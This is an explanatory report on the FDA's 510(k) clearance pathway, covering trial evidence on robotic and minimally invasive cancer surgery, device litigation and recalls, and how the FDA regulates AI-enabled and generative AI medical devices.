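In the final report, disease-free survival was 11.1 percentage points lower after minimally invasive surgery than after open surgery (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 15.8). Minimally invasive surgery therefore failed the non-inferiority test, and because the interval excludes zero, it was also significantly worse.

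The size of the effect on deaths is less certain. In the first report, women in the minimally invasive group died at 6 times the rate of women in the other group, but this estimate was based on only 22 deaths and its confidence interval ran from 1.8 to 20.3. By the final report there had been 38 deaths, and the ratio had fallen to 2.7 (1.3 to 5.6).

None of this would have shown up in a short-term comparison. Salehi and Falconer note that the two groups had similar rates of complications in the six months after surgery and a similar quality of life, so a regulator comparing the operations on those measures would have found them equivalent.

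A study without a comparison group could have missed the problem too, even with years of follow-up. The researchers who planned the trial expected 90% of the open-surgery group to be disease-free at 4.5 years. With their margin of 7.2 points, a rate as low as 82.8% would have looked tolerable, and the rate in the minimally invasive group was 86.0%. That rate looked bad only because the women who had open surgery at the same hospitals did much better than expected.

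### What LACC can say about robots

Surgeons in LACC used ordinary laparoscopy for 84.4% of the minimally invasive operations and a robot for 15.6%. Since 289 women actually had minimally invasive surgery, only about 45 had a robotic operation.

NEJM Journal Watch reported similar results for laparoscopic and robotic surgery, but the 45 patients who had robotic surgery are too few to establish this. At the final report's rates, about seven of them would have relapsed or died of the disease if robotic surgery was as bad as minimally invasive surgery overall, and about two if it was as good as open surgery. Chance could account for a difference that small. LACC is strong evidence against minimally invasive surgery for this cancer as surgeons practised it at the time, but weak evidence about whether the robot made outcomes better or worse.

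Critics have also questioned the surgeons' skill. To take part, a surgeon had to submit two videos and the results of at least ten minimally invasive radical hysterectomies. *The role of minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*, a joint statement from European societies for endoscopic and robotic gynaecology, objects that nobody knows how the organisers judged the videos or how many surgeons they rejected. It adds that all the recurrences in the first report came from 14 of the 33 hospitals, which might point to problems with particular surgeons.

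The clustering is weaker evidence for the skill argument than it seems. That report had only 34 recurrences, so chance alone would have left about 12 hospitals with none, even if all the hospitals had been the same size and equally good. Hospitals that enrolled few women would have been even more likely to have none. The skill argument also does little to support clearance by equivalence, because the robot's label covers any trained surgeon, not only the best.

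Nobody has established why the women did worse. Tumour cells may spill into the abdomen during the operation, perhaps because of an instrument that surgeons insert into the womb to move it. Salehi and Falconer call these explanations mainly theoretical, but they point out that anatomy makes spillage plausible. Cancers of the womb lining, bladder and rectum are fairly well enclosed, whereas a surgeon who cuts the cervix away from the vagina may expose the tumour.

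### Testing the robot itself

Salehi and Falconer accept that LACC sets the current standard of care but argue that 48 recurrences are too few to settle the question definitively. They lead one of three later trials, RACC, which compares robotic with open surgery. The table shows each trial's original design.

| Trial | Region | Compared with open surgery | Planned patients | Main outcome | Margin |
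|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACC | Worldwide | Laparoscopy or robot | 740 | Disease-free at 4.5 years | 7.2 points |
| RACC | Europe | Robot | 768 | Free of recurrence at 5 years | 7.5 points |
| ROCC | North America | Robot | 840 | Disease-free at 3 years | 7 points |
| Chinese trial | China | Laparoscopy or robot | 1,158 | Disease-free at 5 years | 8 points |

The RACC and ROCC trials both ban the uterine manipulator, an instrument for moving the womb during surgery. This could make robotic surgery safer, but a good result would apply only to surgeons who operate without it.

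The RACC researchers enrolled 900 women and published their first results, on complications and recovery, in October 2026. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026), 5.7% of the robotic group had a complication during the operation, compared with 10.0% of the open group, and most of the difference was in minor complications. Within 30 days of surgery, 33.4% of the robotic group and 34.8% of the open group had a complication, and the two groups were about equally likely to need another operation or return to hospital. The researchers called the expected benefits "limited", even though the Intuitive Foundation was one of the trial's funders.

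These results don't cover whether the cancer comes back, because the researchers are still following the women and will report recurrences separately. ROCC will take longer. The GOG Foundation's *A Trial of Robotic Versus Open Hysterectomy Surgery in Cervix Cancer* lists August 2028 as its completion date.

Robotic surgery could pass the RACC trial and still be a few percentage points worse than open surgery. The researchers assumed that 15% of the open group would relapse or die within five years, and their margin extends to 22.5% for the robotic group. The robotic group would have to do better than 22.5% to pass. Salehi and Falconer warn that wide margins could, in theory, allow biocreep, in which successive treatments are each accepted despite being slightly worse than the last.

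The short-term results also depend on what the robot is compared with. Rychlik, Bedyńska and Querleu (2025), in *Correspondence on "Robotic radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer"*, argue that the robot's advantages in blood loss, hospital stay and complications hold against open surgery but not against ordinary laparoscopy. They cite ROBOGYN-1004, a randomised trial in women with gynaecological cancers, which tested whether robotic surgery led to fewer severe complications than conventional laparoscopy and did not find that it did.

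### Bladder and rectal cancer

Robots have done better in trials of other cancer operations. In a British trial called iROC, James Catto of the University of Sheffield and colleagues randomly assigned 338 patients with bladder cancer to robotic or open removal of the bladder. The main measure was the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital in the first 90. The median was 82 days for the robotic group and 80 for the open group, according to Physician's Weekly. Fewer robotic patients had blood clots (1.9% against 8.3%) or wound complications (5.6% against 16.0%). Patients who had open surgery reported a worse quality of life at five weeks and more disability at five and twelve weeks, but these differences faded afterwards.

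HealthDay's *AUA* (2022) called the clinical significance of the extra two days unclear. The drop in clots and wound problems is a clearer benefit, since both can be serious. But 90 days is too short to judge a cancer operation. An earlier trial, RAZOR, provides better evidence on that. Salehi and Falconer cite it as having established that robotic bladder removal was non-inferior to open surgery in controlling the cancer.

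A trial at three Korean hospitals compared the robot with laparoscopy in 295 patients with cancer low in the rectum. About 92% of each group were alive after five years, and survival without a relapse was also similar, according to STITCHES's *Robot matches laparoscopy for rectal cancer survival* (2026). Long-term survival was not the trial's main outcome, and with about 150 patients in each group, the results don't rule out a true difference of six percentage points in either direction. The robot may have controlled the cancer better in patients who had already had chemotherapy and radiation, but this finding came from an unplanned subgroup analysis.

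The cervical result therefore does not apply to every cancer operation, and good results in bladder and rectal surgery do not justify using the robot for cervical cancer. The surgical tasks are much the same in all three, so no one could have predicted this difference by comparing them.

### The FDA's warnings about cancer surgery

On 28 February 2019, three months after the first LACC report, the FDA warned patients and doctors about using robots for mastectomy (removal of a breast) and other cancer surgery. The agency cited "limited, preliminary evidence" that robotic surgery for breast and cervical cancers "may be associated with diminished long-term survival" (Fitzgerald, *FDA Warns of Use of Robotic-Assisted Technology for Mastectomy*). It also said surgeons were using robots for operations it had not authorised.

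The warning showed that many people had misunderstood what the FDA had cleared. Terri Cornelison, an FDA official quoted by The Hospitalist, said the agency had not authorised robots for "any cancer-related surgery". Yet it had cleared the da Vinci for radical prostatectomy and for some throat tumours. The FDA's position makes sense only if clearing a robot for an operation is different from finding that the operation treats cancer as well as the alternatives do. A patient could easily miss that distinction. Intuitive said surgeons and hospitals had told it they were confused, and the FDA later published questions and answers to clarify its position.

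The agency updated the warning on 20 August 2021. *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) repeated that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of robots for mastectomy or for preventing or treating breast cancer. It also mentioned allegations that researchers were running mastectomy studies without the FDA oversight that such risky research requires.

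The update made clear that when the FDA had looked at results in patients, it had generally looked at only the first 30 days. Intuitive did not dispute this. In a statement quoted in *FDA updates safety communication*, from the regulatory news service RAPS, the company said the FDA had not evaluated how using the robots for cancer affected overall survival, recurrence or disease-free survival. CancerNetwork's *FDA advises caution with use of robotically assisted surgical devices for mastectomy* reported that the agency now wanted mastectomy trials to track all three. The agency also asked for rules on when to stop a trial early, and for registries to collect results from ordinary practice.

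FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* argued that a robot is a surgical tool and that the FDA should not expect it to provide a specific benefit against cancer, since it does not expect this of hand-held tools. The blog also pointed out that the 2021 update mentioned no patients injured by robotic cancer surgery.

The first argument has some force, because LACC's results were evidence against laparoscopy with hand-held tools at least as much as against robots. If the FDA wanted survival data for one, it is hard to see why it should not want them for the other. But the second argument requires evidence that could hardly exist, since doctors can seldom trace a particular relapse to how the surgeon operated.

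### Prostate cancer and the insurance records

Prostatectomy had been on the robot's label since 2001, but the FDA did not accept evidence about survival after the operation until 24 May 2024, when it granted clearance K240723. Intuitive wanted to change the label's general precaution that the robot had not been evaluated for cancer outcomes. The FDA narrowed the precaution for prostate cancer, though people sometimes say the agency dropped it. The new wording makes an exception for prostatectomy, "which was evaluated for overall survival", but still gives no assurance about recurrence.

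The study used insurance claims, the records hospitals and doctors create to bill insurers. According to the FDA's summary (2024), researchers identified 24,350 men who had a prostatectomy between July 2007 and December 2014. Surgeons used a robot for 18,949 of them and open surgery for the other 5,401. The researchers used propensity scores to compare men with similar ages, illnesses and years of surgery, and set a non-inferiority margin of two percentage points.

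After five years, 96.13% of the robotic group and 95.65% of the open group were alive. The adjusted difference was 0.20 percentage points in the robot's favour (95% confidence interval from 0.46 points worse to 0.86 better). The trial's margin allowed survival to be up to two points lower with the robot. That was generous, since a two-point difference would have meant nearly 50% more deaths, but the result would also have met a much stricter margin.

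The main weakness is that the men were not randomly assigned to their operations. Those who had robotic surgery were somewhat healthier to begin with, and adjusting for the recorded differences more than halved the robot's apparent advantage. The records lacked some of the most important facts about the cancer. The summary's table of patient characteristics includes no tumour stage or grade, and more than three-quarters of the men had no result for PSA, a blood test that helps doctors judge how serious prostate cancer is. If surgeons tended to choose open surgery for more dangerous tumours, the robot would look better than it was.

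This bias would have to be large, hiding about 1.5 extra deaths per 100 men, before the confidence interval reached the margin. The FDA also calculated that missing death records could explain the finding only if the error differed by more than 28% between the groups. So the study is fairly good evidence that robotic prostatectomy does not cause a large increase in deaths within five years, although the observational studies of cervical cancer surgery had also been reassuring.

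Overall survival is also a crude measure for this disease. The men were 61 on average, and a man can live for many years after his prostate cancer returns, so a robot that left more cancer behind might cause few extra deaths in the first five years. The adjusted results at ten years again slightly favoured the robot, but more than half the men had their operations too recently to be followed for that long.

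The new wording applies to the da Vinci Xi and X. The men in the main analysis had surgery by the end of 2014, the year the Xi reached the market, and Intuitive did not file for the X until 2017, so few of them can have been treated with the Xi and none with the X. A second analysis extended to 2020 and covered 45,215 patients, but the summary gives no separate results for it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from older models, as it does in the company's gynaecology and heart filings.

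## Is the clearance pathway at fault, and what has been done about it?

Surgeons had been removing cancerous prostates with the da Vinci under an FDA clearance for 23 years before the agency accepted evidence on how long the patients lived. Critics of the 510(k) pathway say such gaps result from a rule that only compares a device with its predecessor. The most influential criticism came from a committee that the FDA had asked for advice.

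### The Institute of Medicine's case

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine whether the pathway protected patients as well as it could and whether it promoted innovation. The Institute replied in 2011 that Congress had not designed the pathway to do either, and that nobody had the information to tell whether it helped or hindered innovation.

The committee objected that most clearances were based on predicates whose safety and effectiveness the FDA had never individually assessed. It concluded that the standard itself would have to change for the pathway to become a test of safety, and that better management would not be enough.

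The committee also found that the FDA rarely refused a device for being too new. About 15% of the Class II and III submissions decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and the FDA found 99.5% of those equivalent. That rate excludes any submissions that companies withdrew before a decision. Even so, the technology comparison doesn't seem to have been much of a barrier.

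The committee also criticized the pathway for not distinguishing between devices cleared as tools and devices cleared for specific clinical uses. Eight years later, the FDA had to explain that it had cleared surgical robots for some cancer operations without evaluating them as cancer treatments.

The committee advised the FDA to stop investing in the 510(k) process and to collect the information needed to design a replacement, which Congress would then enact. The new system would combine review before sale with monitoring afterwards. The committee did not specify what evidence the new system should require, and thought comparisons with other devices might still be used.

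It saw no public-health crisis, and said it was not suggesting that "all, many, or even any" cleared devices were unsafe. It complained that nobody could be confident either way. Both the FDA and the industry disagreed with the call to abandon the pathway, according to FDAnews' *IOM* (2011), and the pathway is still in use.

### How much evidence outsiders can see

Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research and her colleagues searched the FDA's databases for scientific data supporting the claims of equivalence for 50 medical implants. They chose the first two implants that the agency cleared in each of five categories in each year from 2008 to 2012. The researchers found such data for eight of the implants (16%) and for 31 of their 1,105 predicates (3%), according to the American College of Cardiology's *New Investigations Target FDA Approval and Safety of Implanted Medical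 Devices* (2014).

The companies may still have tested their devices. The National Center for Health Research's *Lack of Public Scientific Evidence* explains that a company must either provide a public summary of its evidence or supply the same information within 30 days to anyone who asks in writing. The FDA may therefore have seen good data that never appeared online. The centre acknowledges this, but argues that many of the summaries were too thin to meet the legal requirement.

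A surgeon choosing an implant can't tell whether the tests were poor or just unpublished. This mattered most where a predicate had undergone a serious recall, because the researchers found no public evidence on whether the new implant shared the fault.

### The case for the pathway

Defenders of the pathway point out that most cleared devices are never recalled. Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, prepared for the Institute of Medicine, examined 48,402 clearances from 1996 to 2009. Of the devices cleared from 2003 onwards, 98.4% had no recall in their first year, 92.6% had none within five years and 91.5% had none within six, which means about one in twelve had a recall within six years.

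Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) studied clearances from 2008 to 2023 in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*. Manufacturers had recalled 6.2% of the 3,194 plastic surgery devices and 11.4% of the 45,182 other devices. Only 11 of the plastic surgery devices had a Class I recall. The 11.4% is higher than Maisel's figure, but half of those devices had been on the market for almost ten years or longer, which gave faults more time to appear.

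The causes of recalls also support the defence of the clearance pathway. Maisel found that device design accounted for 28.4% of them. Another 28.8% came from poorly controlled manufacturing, 16.3% from faulty materials or components and 7.1% from employees' mistakes. A clinical trial before clearance can't prevent later manufacturing faults, such as a contaminated batch.

Defenders also argue that most changes to a device are small and harmless. Everhart and colleagues found no clear link between recalls and technological differences, which supports this. But Maisel's data give some reason for caution. Manufacturers can use a shorter "Special" 510(k) when they modify their own device, and these made up 34.2% of the clearances with recalls but only 22.3% of those without. This may be because complicated devices are modified more often, which Maisel did not adjust for. Still, 11.9% of recalls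 resulted from a change that went wrong, such as one to a specification, a program or a supplier.

Full trials of every small change would also be slow, since ruling out a rise in complications of even one percentage point can take thousands of patients. The Institute of Medicine itself accepted that large studies before sale are not feasible for many devices, because too few patients use them.

This defence works well when the change is a new hinge on a robot whose results surgeons already know, but badly when the change is a new kind of cancer operation, because the risk may be entirely different even if the machine is identical.

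### Why recalls are a poor measure of harm

A recall can be trivial. Maisel notes that companies sometimes issue one when the chance of a malfunction or injury is below 1%. In the total reported by Dhawan and colleagues, a recall of two lasers whose labels lacked a "DANGER" symbol counts as one device. So does a recall of about 4 million units of a breast tissue expander, issued because its type of textured surface was associated with a rare lymphoma.

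Recall rates can also make devices look safer than they are, because a recall requires someone to identify a fault. In Maisel's data, only 30% of the death reports on cleared devices involved devices that had been recalled. A report doesn't prove that the device caused the death, but counting recalls alone would leave out the other 70% of these reports. In the cervical cancer trial, LACC, women did worse after minimally invasive surgery even though nobody had identified a defect in the instruments that could have led to a recall.

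Comparing recall rates between regulatory routes can be just as misleading. Dhawan and colleagues cite a study of 28,556 devices by Dubin and colleagues, in which devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of cleared ones, and 7.3 times the hazard of a Class I recall. Devices that need premarket approval, such as replacement heart valves, are riskier to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that stricter review made them more dangerous.

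So recall rates can't show whether the pathway is safe, but they are reasonable evidence that most cleared devices don't have obvious faults.

### If robots had needed premarket approval

The US Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008) describes the stricter route. The manufacturer submits every study it knows of, a full account of the device's components and how it makes them, and the proposed label. The FDA may ask for more data. It weighs the probable benefits against the risks for the uses on the label. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing or label that affects safety or effectiveness. The FDA judges the change by largely the same criteria as the original application.

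This might not have made much difference for the first da Vinci, because Intuitive had already run a randomised trial on the two operations named on the label. The FDA would have examined more closely how the robot was manufactured and might have limited it to those two operations, but it would probably have had much the same evidence from patients.

Premarket approval would have made a bigger difference for the robot's later uses. In 2005 Intuitive won clearance for gynaecology by comparing surgical tasks, without citing any results from patients. Under premarket approval, the FDA would have had to find reasonable assurance that the robot was safe and effective for that use, and it would very likely have asked for a clinical study.

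It is much less certain that that study would have caught the problem with cervical cancer, since the harm did not show up in short-term results. LACC took ten years to produce its first results, so a similar trial begun in 2005 would have reported in about 2015. Under the rules for premarket approval, the FDA would not necessarily have required such a trial, especially when the observational studies favoured minimally invasive surgery.

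Delay would have helped some patients and harmed others. At LACC's final rates, for every 1,000 women with early cervical cancer who had open surgery instead of minimally invasive surgery, about 111 fewer would have relapsed or died within 4.5 years. But at the rates in the British bladder cancer trial, for every 1,000 patients who had open surgery instead of robotic surgery, about 64 more would have had blood clots and 104 more would have had wound problems.

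Both estimates are rough. Even if the robot had been kept out of gynaecology, surgeons could still have used hand-held laparoscopic instruments, as they did for most of the minimally invasive operations in LACC. The surgeons in the bladder trial may also have been more skilled with the robot than most surgeons were in 2005. Still, the figures are a good argument for judging operations separately. The FDA could have let surgeons use the robot for fibroids while it waited for survival data on cervical cancer.

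ROBODOC, the bone-milling robot, did not get American clearance until some 16 years after it was first used on patients. The delay kept most Americans away from a robot that German hospitals had abandoned. But patients in the American trials did as well with the robot as without it, so it isn't clear whether the delay protected anyone.

Premarket approval also leaves questions for studies begun after a device is approved. Researchers at the Pew Charitable Trusts examined 223 of these studies, covering 158 devices. According to the American College of Cardiology, the researchers found that small samples, delays and unpublished results could make the studies less useful to doctors.

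### When patients can sue

Injured patients can sue a manufacturer, which gives it a reason to be careful even if the FDA's review was light. But federal law forbids states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Manufacturers have argued that this bars many lawsuits, because a verdict against them would amount to a new state requirement.

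Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor suspected the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart, which the FDA had cleared in 1982. In the US Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the manufacturer argued that the clearance protected it from claims about the lead's design. The court disagreed and allowed Lohr to sue. It said the 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence, not safety", and noted that a review took 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. The FDA had only let Medtronic sell a lead that resembled older ones, without requiring any particular design, and had warned the company not to present the clearance as official approval.

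Charles Riegel's case had the opposite outcome. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in his coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the limit on the label. In 2008 the US Supreme Court barred the suit he and his wife had brought. The FDA had granted the catheter premarket approval, judging this specific design and label acceptable, so a state jury could not demand something different. The decision did not settle whether patients could still sue over violations of the federal rules.

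A manufacturer that takes the easier route to market therefore gets less protection in court, which makes up for some of the weakness of the 510(k) review. Intuitive's $77 million in charges over its electric scissors and their covers shows the cost can be substantial. But lawsuits work best for injuries that a patient can trace to a device, and patients can seldom trace the return of a cancer to one.

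One case against Intuitive concerned what it had told a hospital. Fred Taylor had his prostate removed with a da Vinci robot at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State in September 2008. The Washington Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017) recounts that his surgeon had done about 80 to 100 open prostatectomies but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor was the first patient he operated on with the robot without supervision.

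Intuitive advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or previous lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such operations. His rectum was torn during the procedure, and the surgeon had to switch to open surgery. Taylor was left incontinent and unable to walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

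After the surgeon and the hospital settled, a jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in its warnings to the surgeon. The state supreme court threw out that verdict and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. The vote was six to three, according to the Associated Press (2017). The hospital let surgeons operate alone after two supervised procedures, but experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 procedures to become confident with the robot.

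In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, Miller (2017) called the ruling an "unwarranted expansion" of the law. The state's hospital association had also sided with Intuitive, arguing that a hospital is not best placed to choose a patient's procedure. That is true, but the hospital chooses who may operate, and it can hardly set sensible training requirements without knowing the risks.

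If the da Vinci had gone through premarket approval, *Riegel* would probably have blocked much of this lawsuit, because the FDA would have approved the robot's warnings. Requiring that stricter route for surgical robots would have given patients more evidence before surgery but less ability to sue if they were injured.

### What the FDA has changed

The FDA has tried to improve the pathway without replacing it. On 7 September 2023 it issued three draft guidance documents, which cover choosing predicates, when a 510(k) needs clinical data, and implants (FDA, *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program*, 2023).

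The first would have manufacturers look for four things in a predicate, according to Lockwood's *FDA new guidance for predicate devices*. The predicate should be a device that the FDA cleared using well-established methods, that performs at least as well and as safely as expected, that has no outstanding safety problems related to its design or use, and that has had no recall related to its design.

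This addresses one of the critics' main complaints, since companies would be less comfortable picking a poor predicate just because it was legal. BioWorld suggested the industry might see the draft as little more than an attempt to limit its choice of predicates. But the advice is not binding, and the law still allows a company to cite almost any device legally on the market.

The drafts have also moved slowly. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put all three on its "under construction" list, below the two lists of documents the agency planned to publish. The same list included guidance on surgical robots and on the general-to-specific rule, which had let Intuitive add whole specialties to its label.

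In late September 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for surgical robots, and it made finishing the guidance a priority for the following year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. There are now many more robots for it to cover. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* counted 49. Surgeons continuously control 42 of them, but three can generate a surgical plan for an individual patient, so comparing those three with hand-held tools is even less informative.

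## How has the same pathway handled AI medical devices?

Most medical devices that contain AI reached the American market through the same pathway as surgical robots. The technology firm IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries in the 4 September 2026 update of the FDA's public list of these devices, of which 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that a study in the journal Cureus found the same share in an earlier version of the list, with 1,376 of 1,430 devices cleared by equivalence.

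The true number of AI devices is probably higher, because the FDA finds entries by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. The agency warns on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive. A device might be missing if its manufacturer described its neural network only as "advanced image processing".

### How a trained model can match software that was never trained

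Suppose an older program measures a heart chamber on an ultrasound scan by following rules a programmer wrote, and a newer one does the same job with a model trained on thousands of scans that doctors outlined by hand. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) says that a device with AI can be equivalent to one without it under the usual test, which requires that the AI not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

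There is a good case for this. Both programs produce a measurement, and reviewers can check how far each measurement is from an expert's. The manufacturer can also freeze the model after training, so it doesn't change once it is on sale.

But whether the questions are the same depends on how broadly reviewers phrase them. A trained model can fail on patients who were rare in its training data, such as children, and nobody can find the mistake by reading its rules. Reviewers of the older program never had to ask who was in the training data. The FDA could have treated training data as a new question, as it did heat in its embryo laser example. Instead, it asks manufacturers for more evidence, including on whether the device works similarly well for patients of different races, sexes and ages.

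*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) analyzed the predicate networks of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021, and found that more than a third had a device without AI as their immediate predicate. Experience with such a predicate could reveal little about the faults specific to a trained model. The AI devices weren't necessarily unsafe, since their manufacturers may have tested them well.

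Devices for different organs can also share a product code in the FDA's records. Lenz (2025) points out in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* that the agency's list gives each device's primary product code. A code may describe what the software does rather than which part of the body it examines. For example, one code covers software that looks for urgent findings on scans and alerts a specialist, and it can apply both to a tool that detects bleeding in the brain and to one that detects blood clots in the lungs.

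The two tools have a similar role, because each only changes the order in which doctors look at scans. But a lung specialist can't predict how many lung clots one tool will miss from the other's high detection rate for brain bleeds, so the manufacturer has to measure that on lung scans. Intuitive's comparisons of surgical tasks had the same weakness, although running software on a few hundred stored scans is much easier than running a trial of a new operation.

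### The evidence behind the clearances

Siontis and colleagues examined the public records of all 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024, in a JAMA Network Open study that RAPS (2025) summarised. Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%) and said they had not done one for almost a quarter. For the rest, it was unclear from the records whether there had been a study. Only 2.4% of the 505, or about 12 devices, had a randomised trial.

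This is a far larger share than the 7.3% of robot clearances with clinical data, but the two figures measure different things. A clinical performance study of an AI device can consist of running the software on old scans and comparing its answers with those of doctors, which doesn't require changing any patient's treatment. The count also leaves out unpublished studies.

Evidence that AI devices improve patients' health is much rarer. A team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined 1,357 devices and found that manufacturers had tested only three for such improvements before the devices reached the market, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. This is compatible with the 12 randomised trials, because a trial can measure how accurately or quickly doctors read scans without following what happens to the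 patients.

How much this matters depends on the device. A program that measures a heart chamber more consistently hardly needs a survival trial, but one that finds more small tumours might, because some of those tumours would never have harmed anyone. It could score higher on accuracy yet lead to more unnecessary surgery without helping anyone live longer.

A study in JAMA Health Forum covered 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, of which 60 (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for 182 recalls in total. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

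The 43% is a share of recalls, not of all AI devices. Even if all 60 recalled devices had been recalled in their first year, 94% of AI devices would have got through that year without a recall. The figure is also partly a result of how new the devices are, since a device authorised in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by the time the researchers looked.

Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed up the list of 903 devices and found that recalls were more likely when the public record lacked information about clinical studies. Faults might have gone undetected because studies were missing, but a company that documents its studies poorly may also be careless in other ways. They also estimated that devices with problems of incorrect use had 3.3 times the recall hazard, but the 95% credible interval was wide (0.97 to 10.71) and included no effect.

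### Clearing a change before anyone makes it

AI developers often retrain a model when they have more data. Normally, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety needs a new 510(k). A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for such changes in advance. The FDA authorised these plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote them into law in December 2022.

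The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how these plans work, and Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025) reported that the agency issued final guidance on them in August 2025. One hypothetical device in the 2024 text is an intensive care program that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms.

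The manufacturer must first describe the planned change in specific terms, including whether staff or software will install the update, whether every hospital will get the same version, and how often updates will come.

Next, the company writes a protocol for collecting new data, keeping the test cases separate from the training cases, retraining the model and telling hospitals about the update. The protocol also sets the standard an update must meet. In the FDA's example, false alarms must fall significantly, and the share of unstable episodes that the program detects must stay within a set margin of the original version's. The company must commit to dropping any update that fails for reasons it can't resolve.

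The last part is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each planned change and of all the changes together. The FDA reviews the whole plan along with the device. After clearance, the manufacturer can retrain the model, run the tests, record the results and release the update without asking the FDA again.

The FDA leaves the numbers in its example blank. Suppose the original program detects 90% of unstable episodes and the margin is two percentage points, so the whole confidence interval for an update has to lie above 88%. The manufacturer tests two successive updates on 3,000 episodes each.

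| Version | Episodes detected (95% interval) | False alarms per patient per day |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10 |
| First update | 89.5% (88.4 to 90.6) | 8 |
| Second update | 88.8% (87.7 to 89.9) | 7 |

The first update passes, but the second fails because its interval extends below the 88% limit. If the manufacturer had compared the second update only with the first, the limit would have been 87.5% and the second update would have passed. The FDA asks for tests against both the original device and the latest version, which protects against predicate creep.

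The law adds a similar protection for predicates. A manufacturer that uses this program as a predicate must compare its device with the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. But if the FDA later clears the updated program in a new 510(k), that version can become a predicate too, and the agency doesn't intend to review the earlier changes again. If the next plan starts from the updated version, the detection rate could fall by another two points.

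A plan also limits what the device is for. In the FDA's example, the retrained program turns out to predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another FDA example, a manufacturer has software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and retrains it on the same images to find collapsed lungs. The software is just as accurate at the new task, but this use also needs a new submission. This is stricter than the general-to-specific rule that the FDA applied to surgical robots.

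Under the plan, the manufacturer runs the tests itself, and the FDA does not check each result before the update reaches patients. Someone also has to decide whether the margin is acceptable. At a detection rate of 88%, the program would miss 1,200 of every 10,000 episodes instead of 1,000. Fewer false alarms might make up for that if nurses respond faster to the alarms that remain, but the tests in the example don't measure whether more patients survive.

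Some real plans give the manufacturer a lot of freedom. In December 2023, the FDA cleared Beacon Biosignals' software for identifying sleep stages from brain signals. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that the software's plan allows changes to the machine learning model itself and to the processing before and after it. When so much of the software can change, its safety depends mostly on the tests in the plan.

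### Testing generative AI like a doctor

Change control plans work best when the manufacturer can say in advance what a device will do. This is harder to say for a device that uses generative AI, which produces new text or images in response to almost any request. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency says on its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change.

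According to the paper, the usual approach may not work for generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that reviewers of ordinary software rely on tests of a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but that the range may be too large for this to be practical with generative AI. The FDA is therefore considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. Examiners test medical students on a range of skills, rather than on every patient they might meet, and supervisors then watch them at work.

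The first part would be a set of benchmark tests. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements, covering safety, clinical skill, reliability across patients and conditions, and the abilities of systems that carry out tasks by themselves. For instance, testers would check whether a chatbot recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, and whether a user can talk it into giving advice outside its purpose. Excessive caution would also count against the chatbot, so it could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

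The second part would be clinical confirmation. For a low-risk device, this might mean testing the software on past patients' records, or running it during real care with its answers hidden from doctors. A riskier device might need a prospective study. Risk would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on a cream for poison ivy would be low-risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would be high-risk.

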